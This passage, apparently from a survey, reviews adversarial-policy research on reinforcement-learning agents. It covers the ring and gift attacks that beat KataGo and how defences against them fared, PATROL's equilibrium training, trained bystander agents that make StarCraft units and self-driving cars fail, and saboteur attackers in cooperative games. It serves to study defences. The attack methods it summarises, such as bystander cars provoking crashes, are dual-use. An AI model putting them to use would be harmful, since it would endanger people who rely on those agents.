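People transferred the strategy much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. The same expert beat Leela Zero searching with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

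Many Go programs therefore share the weakness, and direct transfer probably had low success rates because KataGo's network predicted the other programs' moves poorly. A copy of a private program would give better predictions, but nobody appears to have tested this. A person who learns the strategy from published games needs no copy and sends no queries, so defences against copying can't stop them.

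### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94% of games without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo.

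The second defence repeats the cycle of attack and retraining. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, which then trained against the improved program.

The third defence uses a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

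The last column of the table compares the computing power used to train the attacker (and any earlier attacker it started from) with the computing power used to train the program.

| Defence | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
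| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
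| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rules against repetition then stop it from recapturing. All the other attackers in the table used variations on the ring that differed in its size or the stones inside it. An amateur can easily defend against these variations, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring first. Against the separately trained attacker, an amateur only needs to avoid filling the last empty point beside their own stones. The retrained programs had seen many examples of the ring but had not learned a defence that covered its variations.

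The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Its 467% figure is high mainly because the transformer trained for a short time. Adapting the original attacker to it through further training took less computing power than training the transformer.

Retraining did make some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate against the program from the nine rounds fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. But the program also became a weaker player. With equal search, the ordinary KataGo network from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against it.

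Nobody appears to have published a later test of defences for Go. Tseng and colleagues mention concurrent work on a network that combines the two designs. That network handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

### What retraining costs each side

Countering a known attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues measured computing power in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 5,100 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the program to resist them. On average, each attack therefore took about 570 GPU-days to find and 30 to counter, while training the original program took about 21,700.

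The attacker's next success can also take little compute, because an old attack is a good starting point. The ring attacker that beat the May 2024 version took only about 290 GPU-days of training beyond an attacker from 2023. The separately trained attacker started from an early version that did not yet use the ring, and after 500 GPU-days it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits.

Wang and colleagues thought that with much more retraining, exploiting KataGo might eventually require too much compute. Later results show little sign of this. At 4,096 visits, the best ring attackers won 47%, 65% and 75% of their games against successive versions. The attackers differed, so these figures don't prove that KataGo became more vulnerable.

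Waiting for attacks and fixing each one takes little computing, but the agent keeps failing until the fix is ready. To stay ahead, the owner has to find the attacks first, which takes the most computing. Nine rounds didn't exhaust even the variations on one strategy, and an attacker needs only one that works. Waiting may be reasonable for a game program, but not for a vehicle whose first failure could injure someone.

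### PATROL and the search for an equilibrium

Repeated retraining can also cycle through the same strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If the first player always shows heads, an attacker learns to show tails. Retraining teaches the first player to show tails, the attacker switches to heads, and neither ever settles. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *PATROL* that repeated retraining also failed to settle in the running game, Pong and StarCraft II, a strategy video game.

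The first player can escape the cycle by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, because no opponent can then win more than half the games on average. If both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium satisfies:

V(π₁, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂)

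V is the first player's expected return, the starred policies are the equilibrium pair, and π₁ and π₂ are any other policies. The right-hand inequality is the useful one for a defender because it means that no opponent can push the return of π₁* below its equilibrium value.

PATROL searches for such a pair in four steps:

1. Create several policies for each side. The main tests used two.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in the collection that gives it the most trouble.
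3. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO, and update a network that estimates returns.
4. Repeat, then keep the strongest policy for each side.

The researchers prove that this process approaches an equilibrium, assuming suitable learning rates, accurate estimates of the return, and a collection large enough to contain each policy's strongest possible opponent. A real training run can't ensure all of these conditions. Two policies per side are unlikely to meet the last one in a complex game, so the guarantee doesn't certify any particular trained network.

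PATROL still did well in tests on six games, including the running game, Pong and StarCraft II. The researchers trained some new attackers with Gleave and colleagues' method and others with the surrogate-based one. On average, neither kind did better against a PATROL policy than the opponent trained alongside that policy. In a sumo game between four-legged robots, PATROL's advantage over ordinary training was too small to be clear. Training with PATROL took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary self-play, in which a policy practises against copies of itself.

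A guaranteed minimum can also be low. In the running game, one side's PATROL policy won only 24% of games against the other side's, so that side might lose most games even at a perfect equilibrium. The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games in which both players act at the same time. Go players take turns, so Guo and colleagues expect PATROL could work there as a practical defence without the guarantee. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that train against a growing population of strategies or aim for an equilibrium.

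### A third party that never joins the task

Many real settings have more than two participants, some with no part in the agent's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained apparently neutral bystanders to make other agents fail. For example, a few cars could cause crashes among a rival company's self-driving vehicles without competing with them directly.

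The attacker can't see the victims' private rewards, so it earns its own reward by damaging the victims or delaying their task. It also sees only part of the environment, so a recurrent network learns to estimate the attacker's reward at each step from a sequence of partial observations. This network estimates how much harm the attacker is doing rather than modelling the victim's policy.

The tests used StarCraft II battles and a driving simulator:

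| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, map "1m" | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, map "1c_vs_30zg" | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, map "8m" | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, map "MMM" | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victims and three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim and three attackers | 72% | 28% |

Three cars can obstruct a junction without any training, so an owner who repeats this test should also run it with untrained bystanders that drive at random or stop in the way.

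Peng and colleagues then tried three countermeasures. Retraining the victims against fixed attackers on one StarCraft map raised their success under attack from 0% to 80%, but cut their success without an attack from 95% to 35%. CAMP, a noise-based defence designed for tampered observations, made almost no difference on the "1m" map, where success under attack was 6% with it and 4% without. At the junction, success under attack was 44% with CAMP and 28% without. Success without an attack was also higher with CAMP, at 82% compared with 72%, so part of the gain may not come from resisting attackers.

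Defences against input noise assume that the true state stays the same while the observation changes slightly. An opponent changes the true state, for example by driving into the agent's lane, and the agent observes this accurately. The change can be much larger than any perturbation used in training, and the agent should respond to it, so a guarantee that its action won't change would be unhelpful. Detectors of false observations would not catch the attack, because the observations are accurate.

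PATROL did better on the "1m" map, with one victim and one attacker. The victim succeeded in 82% of games under attack, but the defender had prior knowledge of the attacker. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim's success rate fell to 38%. PATROL also assumes a zero-sum game, and traffic isn't one. A car trained to an equilibrium among drivers who all want to get home isn't prepared for a driver willing to crash deliberately.

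Researchers have begun to study attacks and defences outside the zero-sum case. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) dropped the zero-sum assumption when training attackers and found that victims retrained against these attackers became more resistant. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed a provable defence for a setting where the attacker may have only partial control of the other participant.

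Agents that cooperate with a partner need a different kind of training. An attacker trained only to lower the team's score learns to stop doing its share of the work. In one coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an attacker collected no coins, so every victim scored zero whatever it did. The paper's method trains attackers that can't sabotage the team this way and have to find real weaknesses in the victim. Policies trained against these attackers scored well against new attackers of the same kind.
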